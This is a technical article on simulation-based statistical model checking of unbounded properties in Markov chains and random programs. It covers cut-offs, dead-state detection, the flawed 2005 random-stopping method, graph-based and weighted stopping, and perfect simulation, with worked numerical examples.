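# Simulation-based checking of properties without a time limit and of random processes that may never end

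## What it means to check a property with no time limit

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an event in a system that behaves at random. The tester builds a model of the system, simulates it many times, and uses the proportion of simulations in which the event happened to estimate its probability, with a margin of error. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) lists case studies in hardware, biology and cybersecurity. The main alternative, numerical model checking, computes the probability from a full description of the system's states, which for realistic models can be too large for any computer to handle. Simulation doesn't need this description. According to *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010), the tester only has to be able to execute the system and draw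 sample executions with the right probabilities. However, every choice in the system must have a probability attached, because otherwise there is no distribution to draw from.

Much of the early work concerned events with a deadline. Younes and Simmons (2006), in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties*, combined simulation with hypothesis testing, which bounds the probability of a wrong answer. A deadline ensures that every simulation ends, but many properties of interest have none. An engineer may want to know whether a protocol ever deadlocks, or whether a plant ever reaches a dangerous state. Budde and colleagues note that such unbounded properties dominate the standard collections of test models. A simulation may then run forever, so the tester needs a way to stop it without invalidating the estimate. The hardest case is finding an upper bound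 on the probability that a catastrophe ever occurs. Whether sampling can provide this bound depends on what the tester already knows about the system.

### Chains, runs and dead states

The usual model is a discrete-time Markov chain, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, and for each state a list of probabilities for the next one. The next state depends only on the present state. A *run* is one execution of the chain, a sequence of states that may be infinite. A computer can produce only a finite beginning of a run, and the probability of that beginning is the product of the one-step probabilities along it.

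A *closed component*, or bottom strongly connected component (BSCC), is a set of states that a run never leaves once it enters, and in which every state can reach every other. The smallest example is a single state whose only transition leads back to itself. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) recall in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* that, in a finite chain, the states a run visits infinitely often form a closed component with probability 1. Nearly every run therefore eventually enters a closed component and stays there.

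A *dead state* is a state from which the event of interest can no longer happen. Whether a state is dead depends on the event, so a state can be dead for "the system fails" but not for "the system restarts". If a closed component contains no failure state, all its states are dead for failure. A state outside every closed component is also dead for failure if no path from it reaches a failure state.

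Most of the literature states its events as *until* properties. An until property requires one condition to hold until a second becomes true, and the second must become true at some point. "The pump keeps running until the tank is full" is an example. If the tank fills and the pump has run throughout, the property holds on that run. If the pump stops early, the property fails, and the tester sees it fail. The property also fails if the pump keeps running but the tank never fills, but the tester can never observe that failure.

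A *time-bounded* until property adds a limit of *c* steps, so the tester knows the answer after at most *c* steps. An *unbounded until* property has no such limit. If the first condition always holds, the property reduces to "the second condition eventually becomes true". If the second condition is also that the system is in a failure state, the probability of the property is the *eventual-failure probability*, which is the probability that the system ever reaches a failure state.

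### From runs to an interval

Legay and Delahaye attach to each simulation a variable that takes the value 1 if the run satisfies the property and 0 if it does not. Let *p* be the unknown probability of a 1, and let $\hat p$ be the proportion of 1s among *n* independent runs. Okamoto proved in 1959 that

$$\Pr(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

a bound that many authors name after Hoeffding, who generalised it. The same bound holds for errors in the other direction, so the chance of missing by $\varepsilon$ or more on either side is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Let $\alpha$ be the allowed chance that the reported interval $\hat p \pm \varepsilon$ is wrong. Setting the bound to at most $\alpha$ and solving for *n* gives the fixed sample size

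$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95 per cent confidence and a half-width of 0.01, the formula divides ln 40, about 3.689, by 0.0002, which gives 18,445 runs. Halving the half-width quadruples that number, while moving to 99 per cent confidence raises it only to 26,492. The formula is safe but gives more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues calculate that the standard Clopper-Pearson interval needs at most 9,701 runs for 95 per cent confidence and a half-width of 0.01. They call a method *sound* if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever the true value is. Both methods are sound.

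The formula does not include the number of states, so a chain with three states and a chain with a billion both need 18,445 runs. Daca and colleagues compare this to an opinion poll, where precision depends on how many people the pollster asks and not on the size of the country. The formula does assume that each run gives a correct 0 or 1, and Legay and Delahaye add that it must do so in finite time. They say this generally restricts the method to bounded properties.

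### A chain in which most simulations never end

A chain small enough to solve by hand shows how often a simulation can fail to end. From the start state, a run moves to the goal with probability 0.1, enters a dead state with probability 0.5, and stays in the start state with probability 0.4. The dead state leads only to itself.

Let *x* be the probability of ever reaching the goal from the start. The first step reaches it at once with probability 0.1. With probability 0.5 the run is lost, and with probability 0.4 it is back where it began, with the same prospects as before. Hence

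$$x = 0.1 + 0.5 \cdot 0 + 0.4x, \qquad 0.6x = 0.1, \qquad x = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The chances of arrival at step one, step two and so on add up to the same value, 0.1 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …) = 0.1/0.6.

Now suppose the tester stops a simulation only when it reaches the goal. The other 5/6 of runs enter the dead state and never end. Of the 18,445 runs in the earlier calculation, about 15,371 would still be going when the tester gave up. The chance that ten runs in a row all finish is about one in 60 million. Discarding the unfinished runs makes things worse, because every finished run has reached the goal, so the estimate would be 1 instead of 1/6.

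The diagram shows which state is dead, but a tester who sees only "goal" or "not yet" at each step cannot tell the dead state from the start state, since both produce a string of "not yet". In this chain, the chance that a run is still in the start state after 20 steps is 0.4 to the power 20, about one in 91 million, so a run that still shows "not yet" is almost certainly in the dead state. But to draw this conclusion, the tester needs to know the figure 0.4. *Statistical verification of probabilistic properties with unbounded until* (Younes, Clarke and Zuliani, 2010) presents two solutions, one that finds dead states by analysing the chain in advance and one that ends runs at random and corrects for doing so. Budde and colleagues use a simpler rule in their own tool. They assume that every closed component of the model is a single state, which a simulator can recognise with little computation.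 This is true of most verification models.

### What a finite run can show

Once a run reaches a failure state, the tester knows that the run fails, whatever happens later. But a million steps without a failure don't by themselves rule out a later one, so the tester needs some further fact about the system to conclude that the run will never fail.

Daca and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which half of all runs go to a target state *r* and the other half enter a pair of states, *t* and *u*, and move between them. After about ten steps, a tester may well suspect that *t* and *u* form a closed component and record a 0. But the observations are equally compatible with a transition from *u* to *r* that has not happened yet. If that transition exists, however rare it is, a run that keeps returning to *u* eventually takes it with probability 1, so the probability of reaching *r* is 1,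 not 0.5.

Making the experiment larger does little to solve this problem. Suppose the hidden transition has a probability of one in ten billion per visit, and the tester makes 18,445 runs of 1,000 steps each. That is about 18.4 million steps, so the chance that any run takes the hidden transition is below 0.2 per cent. The tester will almost certainly see the same behaviour as if the transition did not exist, and will report 0.5 ± 0.01 when the true value is 1. If *r* is a failure state, the tester has underestimated the risk of failure. A longer experiment would catch this transition but could still miss a rarer one. Later work turned this point into a formal impossibility result. Daca and colleagues observe that a tester can get statistical guarantees for time-bounded properties from a complete black box. For unbounded properties, the tester needs some information about the chain, which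 may be anything from a lower bound on its transition probabilities to its entire graph.

When every run has a definite outcome, a set of runs without a failure can support an upper bound on the failure probability. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on the automated synthesis of control policies, relies on a theorem of this kind, in which an algorithm tests samples and either returns counterexamples or, if it finds none, bounds the failure probability with a stated confidence. If the failure probability were above *b*, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs would be below $(1-b)^n$. For *b* = 0.01 this falls below 0.05 at *n* = 299, so 299 runs without a failure justify the claim "at most 1 per cent" with 95 per cent confidence. The theorem applies to a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every sample. The tester can compute that function for "fails within 1,000 steps". For "ever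 fails" the function still exists, but the tester cannot evaluate it on a run that has merely not failed so far, so 299 such runs give no upper bound on the probability of eventual failure.

### Halting, failing ever and failing by a deadline

Whether a random program halts and whether a system ever fails are both questions about whether a run reaches a certain kind of state, with no limit on when. The *halting probability* is the probability that the program ends by itself. Halting is usually the desired outcome, so observed halts support the conclusion a tester hopes for, while observed failures count against it. Halting can also settle the question of failure, because a run that halts without having failed can't fail later. If a program halts with probability 1, a tester who waits long enough therefore learns whether each run fails.

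Programs add a further difficulty because their variables may have no upper limit, so the number of states may be infinite. For example, suppose a counter starts at 1, goes up by one with probability 2/3 and down by one with probability 1/3, and halts at 0. Its halting probability *h* satisfies $h = \tfrac13 + \tfrac23 h^2$, because after a step up the counter is at 2 and must fall by one twice to halt. The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is correct because the counter drifts upwards, so half of all runs never halt. Yet the counter can still fall to 0 from any value, so no state is dead for halting, and a method that waits for runs to enter dead states would wait forever. The runs that never halt also don't settle in a closed component.

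The probability of failure within a fixed time is easy to check, and it may be the right property to check for a mission of known length. It is also a lower bound on the probability of eventual failure, since every failure by step *c* counts as an eventual failure, but the eventual-failure probability can be much higher. If the goal in the earlier chain, which is reached with probability 1/6, is treated as the failure state, the probability of failure within *c* steps is $(1 - 0.4^c)/6$. After ten steps, this is within 0.00002 of 1/6. In a slower chain, each step might lead to failure with probability 0.00001, to the dead state with probability 0.00005, and otherwise leave the state unchanged. The eventual-failure probability is still 1/6, because the chain is still five times as likely to move to the dead state as to fail. But the probability of failure within ten steps is only about 0.0001,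 and it takes about 77,000 steps to come within 1 per cent of 1/6.

The two questions become confused when a tester sets a *cut-off*, a fixed number of steps after which to abandon a run. A run abandoned before its outcome is known is an *undecided run*. *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until* (2019) describes the usual procedure, in which the tester simulates each run up to a maximum length and records 1 if the run has satisfied the unbounded until property by then, and 0 otherwise. This counts an undecided run as one on which the event never happens. On the slow chain, with a cut-off of ten steps and the full 18,445 runs, a tester would expect to record about two failures and would report an eventual failure probability of about 0.0001, plus or minus 0.01.

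## 2002–2012: cutting runs short

The earliest statistical methods checked only events with a deadline. Younes and Simmons introduced their approach in 2002 and still focused on time-bounded properties in 2006. If a run has not reached the goal by the deadline, the tester can correctly record a 0, because the deadline is part of the property. If the property has no time limit, recording a 0 when a run is cut off could be wrong, because the run might have reached the goal later.

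Younes and Simmons fed these results into a *sequential test*, in which the tester decides after each run whether to stop or continue. Legay and Delahaye give an example where the tester must choose between "the probability is at least 0.5" and "the probability is at most 0.3", with target error rates of 20 and 10 per cent. The tester keeps a score that starts at 1, and multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 after every 1 and by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 after every 0. The tester answers "at most 0.3" if the score reaches 4.5 or more, and "at least 0.5" if it falls to 0.125 or less, so five identical results at the start are enough to decide. An undecided run is neither a 1 nor a 0, so the tester has no factor to multiply the score by.

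Sen, Viswanathan and Agha's *Statistical model checking of black-box probabilistic systems* (2004) dealt with deployed systems that the tester can watch but not control. Their algorithm works on whatever traces are available and may answer "don't know". Legay and Delahaye report that Younes found this solution incorrect and proposed another. Younes's 2004 work on black boxes also covered a few unbounded properties. But Sen, Viswanathan and Agha pointed out in *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems* (2005) that his algorithm could not show that the probability of an event *ever* happening is below a given level, which is the claim that matters for a catastrophe. They tried to make this possible in the same paper.

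### Random stopping as a test for dead states

Nearly every run of a finite chain reaches the goal or enters a dead state, so a simulator that could detect dead states could classify almost every run. At each state, it would check whether the run has reached the goal, then whether the state is dead, and simulate another step if neither is true. Sen and colleagues use this loop, so they need a way to tell whether a given state is dead.

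They do this with a separate batch of simulations. The tester pauses the main run and starts these side runs from its current state. At every step, the tester ends a side run with a fixed *stopping probability*, so most side runs are short, but they can be any length. If any side run reaches the goal, the state is certainly not dead, and the main run continues. If none does, the tester declares the state dead and records a 0 for the main run.

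A batch of side runs that all miss the goal is evidence that the state is dead only if a live state would probably have produced a hit. Sen and colleagues therefore assume that a side run from any state that is not dead reaches the goal with probability greater than some threshold $\theta$. The chance that *n* side runs from such a state all miss is then below $(1-\theta)^n$, and the tester chooses *n* to make this bound at most $\delta$, the allowed chance of a misjudgement. With $\theta$ = 0.01, the value they typically used, and $\delta$ = 0.01, the tester needs 459 side runs.

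This takes a lot of computation because the tester repeats the test at every state the main run visits. To keep the total error for one run within $\delta$, Sen and colleagues allow $\delta/2$ at the first state, $\delta/4$ at the second, and so on, so the batches of side runs grow as the main run goes on. A main run that passes through ten states needs about 8,400 side runs, and 18,445 such main runs need about 155 million. Legay and Delahaye call the method extremely slow. To speed it up, Sen and colleagues suggest storing earlier verdicts or testing only a random tenth of the states visited. Skipping states makes the main runs longer but is otherwise harmless, because a run that has entered a dead state stays among dead states, so a later test will find it.

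The test can misclassify a live state as dead but never the reverse, so if the goal is a failure state, every error lowers the estimated risk.

### How far random stopping lowers the probability

A side run may stop before it reaches a goal that it would have reached later, so side runs reach the goal less often than ordinary runs do. Take the earlier three-way chain, in which each step leads to the goal with probability 0.1 and back to the start with probability 0.4. With a stopping probability of 0.1, each of these moves happens only if the run survives the step, which has probability 0.9. The biased value *y* therefore satisfies

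$$y = 0.9\,(0.1 + 0.4y) = 0.09 + 0.36y, \qquad y = \frac{0.09}{0.64} \approx 0.141,$$

compared with a true value of 1/6, or about 0.167.

Sen and colleagues needed a limit on this loss that would hold for every chain. Let *x* be the true probability of reaching the goal from some state, *y* the biased one, *s* the stopping probability and *N* the number of states. Their Theorem 2 is

$$y \ge x\,(1-s)^N, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad x \le \frac{y}{(1-s)^N}.$$

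For the three-way chain, *N* is 3 and the theorem puts the true value between 0.141 and 0.141/0.729 = 0.193, which is correct.

Even if the theorem were true in general, the correction would depend heavily on the number of states, *N*. For the test to work, *y* must exceed $\theta$ at every live state, and the theorem guarantees this only if *x* exceeds $\theta/(1-s)^N$. With $\theta$ = 0.01 and *s* = 0.1, the required value of *x* is about 0.029 for 10 states and 0.93 for 43 states. For 44 or more states it is above 1, which no probability can be, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Sen and colleagues suggest making *s* smaller as the model grows, for example 1/(*cN*) for some constant *c*. This keeps the correction from growing with the model, but the average side run then lasts about *cN* steps. For a model with a million states and *c* = 1, each of the several hundred side runs at each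 state visited would take about a million steps on average.

### What was wrong with the 2005 method

Five years later, He, Jennings and colleagues (2010), in *A bounded statistical approach for model checking of unbounded until properties*, identified two faults in the test for dead states. The test is valid only for models without loops, and it requires a threshold that the user is unlikely to supply correctly. Daca and colleagues were referring to this paper when they later wrote that others had found the 2005 approach incorrect.

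A two-state chain shows why loops matter. At each step, the run reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays where it is, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. With a stopping probability of 0.1, the biased value is 0.009/0.109, or about 0.083. Theorem 2 is therefore wrong, because it gives a lower bound of 0.9², or 0.81, which is almost ten times the biased value.

Each step that a run takes before it reaches the goal reduces the biased value, because the run may be cut short at that step. In a chain without loops, a run cannot visit a state twice on its way to the goal, so it takes fewer than *N* steps and the theorem holds. Loops remove this limit. In the two-state chain, a run takes 100 steps on average to reach the goal, while a side run lasts about ten.

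The mistake in the proof shows even in the three-way chain, where the theorem's bound happens to be correct. Sen and colleagues solve the equations for the true and biased values by eliminating one unknown at a time, and argue that the *i*-th biased value is exactly $(1-s)^i$ times the true one. In the three-way chain, the biased value is 0.140625 and the true value is 1/6. Their ratio is 0.84375, which isn't a whole power of 0.9 because it lies between 0.9 and $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

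The ZeroConf model they used to test the unbounded method also has loops. ZeroConf is a protocol that lets devices choose their own network addresses. From the start, the system enters a row of intermediate states with probability *q*, and otherwise ends safely. At each intermediate state it advances with probability *r* or goes back to the start, and advancing from the last one leads to an error. With ten intermediate states and both probabilities at 0.9, the true error probability is about 0.758. The biased value is about 0.149, but according to the theorem, it should be at least 0.193. This discrepancy doesn't affect the test at the start state, because 0.149 is still far above the threshold of 0.01.

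The harm can be severe when the goal takes longer to reach. In the slow chain, each step leads to failure with probability 0.00001, and the probability of eventual failure is 1/6, well above the 0.0137 that the guarantee requires for three states. But a side run of about ten steps reaches the failure state with a probability of only 0.00009. All 459 side runs therefore miss it in about 96 per cent of cases, although the allowed error was 1 per cent. The tester then declares the start state dead and would report a risk close to zero.

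He and colleagues also objected to the threshold, and repairing the theorem would not resolve that objection. To choose $\theta$ safely, the tester needs a positive lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal from every live state. Someone estimating the probability of a rare failure will seldom have one.

Their own solution modifies the model and tests an equivalent time-bounded property in place of the unbounded one. According to Daca and colleagues, this modification removes the potentially infinite paths and requires knowing the whole graph of the chain. That same year, other researchers showed how to reweight randomly stopped runs to remove the bias.

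### Choosing a cut-off

A simpler approach is to stop each run after *k* steps, with *k* large enough that the remaining underestimate doesn't matter, but it is hard to know how large *k* must be.

The natural rule of stopping when two successive cut-offs give the same estimate can fail if the goal lies behind a long delay. Suppose that the first step of a run leads to failure with probability 0.1, to a dead state with probability 0.5, and into a corridor of 1,000 states with probability 0.4. Each corridor state leads only to the next, and the last leads to failure. The probability of eventual failure is therefore 0.5. But a tester who tries cut-offs of 100, 200 and 500 steps will get an estimate near 0.1 every time, because runs that enter the corridor cannot fail before step 1,001. Taking more samples would only bring the estimates closer to 0.1, and a long enough corridor would cause the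 same error for any larger pair of cut-offs.

Lassaigne and Peyronnet (2008), in *Probabilistic verification and approximation*, relied instead on knowledge of the chain. According to Daca and colleagues, the method's correctness depends on the *subdominant eigenvalue* $\lambda$, a number below 1 that governs how fast the chance of still being undecided shrinks with time. In a simple case, the chance after $k$ steps is eventually roughly proportional to $\lambda^k$. In the three-way chain, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and six steps bring the undecided share below 1 per cent. In the slow chain, $\lambda$ is 0.99994, so this takes about 77,000 steps.

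This rule has two weaknesses. Computing the eigenvalue is as hard as the original verification problem, as Daca and colleagues note about a related method. The eigenvalue also describes only the eventual rate of decline, so the tester needs a bound on the constant in front of $\lambda^k$ as well. In the corridor chain, no run can visit a non-final state twice, so the eigenvalue for the undecided part of the chain is 0, yet 40 per cent of runs remain undecided for 1,000 steps.

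Basu, Ghosh and He (2009), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking Using Bounded Until Properties*, choose the cut-off by estimating what fraction of runs are *decided* by step *k*. This is a better criterion than whether the estimate has settled. A run is decided if it has satisfied the property, or if it has entered a state where the first condition is false and the second is not yet true. The tester first raises *k* until the estimated decided fraction reaches a target close to 1, then uses this *k* as the cut-off and estimates the probability of the time-bounded property with a larger sample.

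Basu and colleagues publish the output of one such search, on a model of the dining philosophers, a standard problem in which neighbours at a table compete for shared forks. They wanted a cut-off by which 99.75 per cent of runs would be decided. With 19,172 runs per estimate, about 1 per cent were decided after 11 steps, 6.7 per cent after 21 and 19.2 per cent after 31. The program extrapolated linearly from the last increase and added 64 steps, and at step 95 it found 98.3 per cent of runs decided. After three more attempts it reached a cut-off of 108 steps, which decided 99.78 per cent. The second phase then used 239,658 runs and estimated the probability of the property at 0.0195.

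The straight-line guess only speeds up the search. A poor guess wastes time, but it cannot by itself justify a cut-off, because the decided fraction must still reach the target. In the corridor chain, a tester who can recognise the dead state would find 60 per cent of runs decided at both step 100 and step 200. The two figures agree, but they are far below the 99.75 per cent target, so the search would continue.

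However, the rule depends on seeing runs violate the property. For "the system eventually fails", the first condition is always true, so no run can violate it, and the only decided runs are those that have reached a failure state. In the three-way chain their share never exceeds 1/6, so the search for a cut-off that decides 99.75 per cent of runs would never succeed. One version of Basu and colleagues' program has a maximum cut-off, 1,000 steps by default, which ends the search but does not solve this problem. The tester must be able to label dead states, and in a safe system most runs end up in these states.

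Jennings's 2011 thesis, *Unbounded-2-bounded*, develops the two-phase method and describes an optimised version inside PRISM, a widely used model checker. The cut-off again depends on both the system and the property, and the program finds it automatically. Jennings reports that the two-phase method succeeded on several models where the existing sampling tools failed to produce a result. The work also led to a journal paper, Jennings, Ghosh and Basu (2011), *A Two-phase Approximation for Model Checking Unbounded Until Properties of Probabilistic Systems*.

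### Counting the undecided runs

The decided fraction can do more than help to choose a cut-off, because it also limits how wrong the final estimate can be. At any cut-off, a run belongs to one of three groups: it has reached the goal, it can no longer reach the goal, or it is undecided. Let $Y_k$ be the probability that a run has reached the goal by step *k*, and $U_k$ the probability that it is undecided. The true probability *x* consists of $Y_k$ plus the probability that a run is undecided at step *k* and reaches the goal later. This last part is at least zero and at most $U_k$, so

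$$Y_k \le x \le Y_k + U_k.$$

Suppose a tester simulates 1,000 runs, of which 30 fail, 950 enter states known to be safe and 20 are undecided. Leaving sampling error aside, the probability of eventual failure is between 3 and 5 per cent. Counting the undecided runs as safe gives 3 per cent, the lower end of that range. Dropping them gives 30/980, or 3.06 per cent, which is no better justified.

Sampling error then widens the range at both ends. The tester needs a lower confidence limit for the share of runs that failed and an upper confidence limit for the share that failed or were undecided. If each limit has a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that either is wrong is at most 5 per cent. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower limit of about 2.0 per cent for 30 failed runs in 1,000, and an upper limit of about 6.5 per cent for 50 failed or undecided runs in 1,000, so the reported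 range should be 2.0 to 6.5 per cent.

More runs would bring these limits closer to 3 and 5 per cent but could not close the gap between them. To close it, the tester has to make the runs longer or recognise more of them as safe. In the corridor chain with a cut-off of 200, the accounting gives a range of 10 to 50 per cent. The true value is 50 per cent because every undecided run goes on to fail. Without more information about the undecided runs, a tester has no reason to choose a smaller upper limit.

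In the dining philosophers example, 0.22 per cent of runs were undecided at the cut-off, so by the same calculation the true probability lies between about 1.95 and 2.2 per cent, ignoring sampling error. A tester who counts the undecided runs again in the second phase doesn't have to rely on the first. This is useful because the search tries several cut-offs, and each attempt is another chance for an unsuitable one to pass by luck.

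If the tester does not know which states are safe, the same 1,000 simulations no longer give a useful upper bound. The 30 failures are still failures, but the other 970 runs are all undecided, so the range becomes 3 to 100 per cent.

### Fixing the run length in advance

A tester who cannot recognise dead states can still get an upper bound by knowing how quickly runs must reach them. For a finite chain, it is enough to know the number of states *N* and the *smallest transition probability* $p_{\min}$, a positive lower bound on every non-zero one-step probability.

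If a run is in a state that is neither the goal nor dead, some path leads from that state to the goal. The shortest such path visits no state twice, so it has fewer than *N* steps. Each step has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, so the run reaches the goal within *N* steps with a probability of at least $p_{\min}^N$. Entering a dead state also settles the outcome, so the chance that the outcome is still open after *N* steps is at most $1-p_{\min}^N$.

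This holds wherever the run is, so the argument can start afresh after every block of *N* steps. After *m* blocks, the chance that the outcome is still open is at most

$$\left(1-p_{\min}^N\right)^m.$$

To make this at most $\eta$, it is enough to take about $\ln(1/\eta)/p_{\min}^N$ blocks, or

$$k \approx \frac{N\,\ln(1/\eta)}{p_{\min}^N} \text{ steps.}$$

The tester counts any run that has not reached the goal after *k* steps as one that never will, without needing to check whether it has entered a dead state. The tester then adds $\eta$ to the upper end of the range. With 30 failures in 1,000 runs and $\eta$ = 0.01, the range shrinks from 3–100 per cent to 3–4 per cent, again ignoring sampling error.

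The drawback is the length of the runs. For 10 states, a $p_{\min}$ of 0.1 and a remainder of 1 per cent, $p_{\min}^N$ is one in ten billion. Each run may then need ln 100 (about 4.6) times ten billion blocks of 10 steps, or about 4.6 × 10¹¹ steps. At ten million steps a second, one run that never reaches the goal takes almost 13 hours, and 18,445 such runs take about 27 years. With 20 states, the length rises to about 9.2 × 10²¹ steps. Daca and colleagues call such bounds, set in advance, exponential in the number of states and highly impractical.

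For most chains the bound is also far higher than necessary. In the three-way chain, *N* is 3 and $p_{\min}$ is 0.1, so the formula gives about 13,800 steps, although six are enough. The shortest path has at most *N* − 1 steps, so using blocks of that length would help a little, reducing the figure for 10 states to about 4.1 × 10¹⁰ steps.

But the exponential growth is unavoidable if the tester knows only *N* and $p_{\min}$. Suppose a model has 10 states in a line, and the last is failure. At each earlier state, the run advances with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the start, as in the ZeroConf model. The run must advance nine times in succession to fail. It eventually does so with probability 1, but this takes more than a billion steps on average, and the chance that it has not yet failed drops to 1 per cent only after about 5 billion steps. Only about one in 1,100 runs of a million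 steps would reach failure. A tester who knows only that the model has 10 states and a $p_{\min}$ of 0.1 cannot rule out this chain, and so cannot safely use a much shorter run.

### Perfect simulation

*Statistical model checking using perfect simulation* (El Rabih and Pekergin, 2009) uses a different method, which Propp and Wilson introduced in 1996. Perfect simulation draws a state from the long-run distribution of a chain without guessing how long to run it. Legay and Delahaye report that it was faster than the 2005 method of Sen and colleagues in Pekergin's experiments. It also covers *steady-state* properties, such as the proportion of time a system spends out of order.

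The technique starts one copy of the chain in every state at some moment in the past and moves all the copies forward to the present with the same random numbers. Once two copies reach the same state, they stay together. If all the copies have merged by the present, their common state does not depend on where they started and is an exact draw from the long-run distribution. Otherwise, the tester starts from further back and reuses the old random numbers for the steps already simulated.

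For example, suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 at each step while it is working, and returns to work with probability 0.5 at each step while it is broken. The tester simulates two copies, one initially working and the other broken, and draws one random number between 0 and 1 per step for both. If the number is below 0.1, both copies become broken. If it is 0.5 or more, both become working. Otherwise, each copy stays as it was. The chance that the copies have not merged after ten steps is 0.4 to the power 10, about one in 9,500. Once they have merged, the machine is broken with probability 0.1/0.6, or 1/6, which is exactly the share of time it spends broken in the long run.

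When there are many states, the tester cannot follow a copy from each one. But sometimes the states can be ordered so that a copy that starts above another never ends up below it. The tester then needs to follow only the highest and lowest copies, because all the others lie between them. Many queues have such an ordering, but arbitrary programs usually don't.

Daca and colleagues point out the more basic restriction that the approach applies only to *ergodic* chains, where every state can reach every other and the run does not follow a fixed cycle. This excludes any chain with both a permanent safe state and a possible failure. In a finite ergodic chain that contains a failure state, a run eventually fails with probability 1. This is true of the machine, although it is broken only a sixth of the time. Ordinary simulation would also end on such a chain, because no run can enter a state from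 which failure is impossible.

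## 2010: two ways to stop a run without biasing the answer

A cut-off and the random stopping of 2005 both record a 0 for some runs that would have reached the goal later, so both push the estimate below the true probability. Younes and colleagues proposed two ways to end runs that keep the estimate *unbiased*, which means that any one experiment can still miss by chance, but the average over many repetitions is the true probability. *Graph-based stopping* ends a run when it enters a dead state, and requires the complete transition graph of the chain. *Weighted stopping*, which requires no graph, ends runs at random and gives successful runs extra weight to make up for those it cut short.

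### Graph-based stopping

The tester finds the dead states by searching backwards from the goal. The search starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds every state that has a transition into the set, until none are left to add. The states outside the set are then dead. The three-way chain moves from its start state to the goal with probability 0.1, to a dead state with probability 0.5 and back to the start with probability 0.4. Here the search begins with the goal and then adds the start state. It never adds the dead state, whose only transition leads back to itself. The sizes of the probabilities don't affect the search, so a transition taken once in ten billion visits counts as much as any other.

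The tester then simulates as usual, recording a 1 for a run that reaches the goal and a 0 for a run that enters a dead state or breaks the first condition of an until property. Stopping at a dead state does not change a run's result, because the run could never have reached the goal from there, so the expected value is also unchanged.

The runs also have to end. In a finite chain whose probabilities do not change over time, they do so with probability 1, because an undecided run has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching the goal in every block of *N* steps. The same argument justified a fixed run length, but there the tester had to know the smallest transition probability $p_{\min}$ to calculate when to stop. Here $p_{\min}$ only has to be positive, because the tester can see when each run is over.

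In the three-way chain, a run now lasts 1/0.6, or about 1.7, steps on average, so the 18,445 runs from the earlier calculation take about 31,000 steps in total.

Graph-based stopping can give a valid upper bound on the probability of eventual failure, because every run has a definite outcome and the standard methods for samples of 0s and 1s apply. With 299 runs and no failures, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of the system ever failing is at most 1 per cent. The bound is valid only if the graph is correct. If the graph omits one transition out of a supposedly dead state, the tester records 0s for runs that could still fail, and more runs will not correct the error.

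The graph also does not help with runs that stay undecided for a long time. In the slow chain, where only six steps in 100,000 lead to failure or to the dead state, an average run takes about 16,700 steps. In the line of ten states, failure is certain but takes over a billion steps on average. That line has no dead state, so the graph does not shorten its runs.

Younes and colleagues argue that sampling is still useful when a program has to build the whole graph, even though sampling was meant to avoid a full description of the states. It still replaces the calculation of probabilities, which is the part of numerical model checking that takes the most computation. To explore the graph, a program can use *binary decision diagrams*, which use regularities in the model to store sets of states in compressed form. The program can then process very many states in one operation without listing them.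 Their experiments showed that how well this works depends on the model.

### A chain with no dead states and runs that never end

The proof that every run ends fails if the probabilities change over time. Younes and colleagues give an example with only a start state and a goal. Step *i* leads to the goal with probability $1/3^i$ and otherwise back to the start. The goal is always reachable, so the graph search finds no dead state and never ends a run early. Yet the chances of reaching the goal at steps one, two, three and so on are at most 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, which add up to 1/2. At least half of all runs therefore never reach it. The exact share is

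$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{3^i}\right)=\frac23\cdot\frac89\cdot\frac{26}{27}\cdots\approx 0.56.$$

This chain has no positive $p_{\min}$, because the probability of moving to the goal eventually falls below any given number. A falling probability does not always prevent runs from ending. If step *i* led to the goal with probability $1/(i+1)$, a run would still be going after *n* steps with probability

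$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which goes to zero, so every run would end with probability 1. What matters is whether the chances at successive steps add up to infinity. The graph is the same in both cases, so it cannot tell the tester which one applies.

### Weighted stopping

At each step, weighted stopping ends the run with probability *s*, as the 2005 method did. But it counts a run that reaches the goal after *n* steps as $(1-s)^{-n}$ instead of 1, while every other run still counts as 0. With *s* = 0.1, a success at step 1 counts as 1.11, one at step 10 as 2.87, and one at step 50 as 194.

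These weights cancel the loss exactly. Take any path of *n* steps that ends at the goal, and let *q* be its probability in the original chain. To complete it, a run must escape being stopped *n* times, which reduces the probability to $q(1-s)^n$. Multiplying by the weight $(1-s)^{-n}$ gives *q* again, and the sum over all paths to the goal is the true probability. In the three-way chain with *s* = 0.1, the expected value is

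$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\underbrace{0.9^n\cdot 0.4^{\,n-1}\cdot 0.1}_{\text{chance of success at step }n}\cdot\underbrace{0.9^{-n}}_{\text{weight}}=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}0.4^{\,n-1}\cdot 0.1=\frac16.$$

Without the weights, the same runs gave 0.141.

The technique is much older than statistical model checking. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam devised it in the 1940s to invert matrices, and Forsythe and Leibler published it in 1950. It applies here because the probabilities of reaching the goal solve a set of linear equations, one for each state, such as *x* = 0.1 + 0.4*x* for the start of the three-way chain. The solution is the infinite sum 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4² × 0.1 + ..., which the weighted runs estimate by random sampling.

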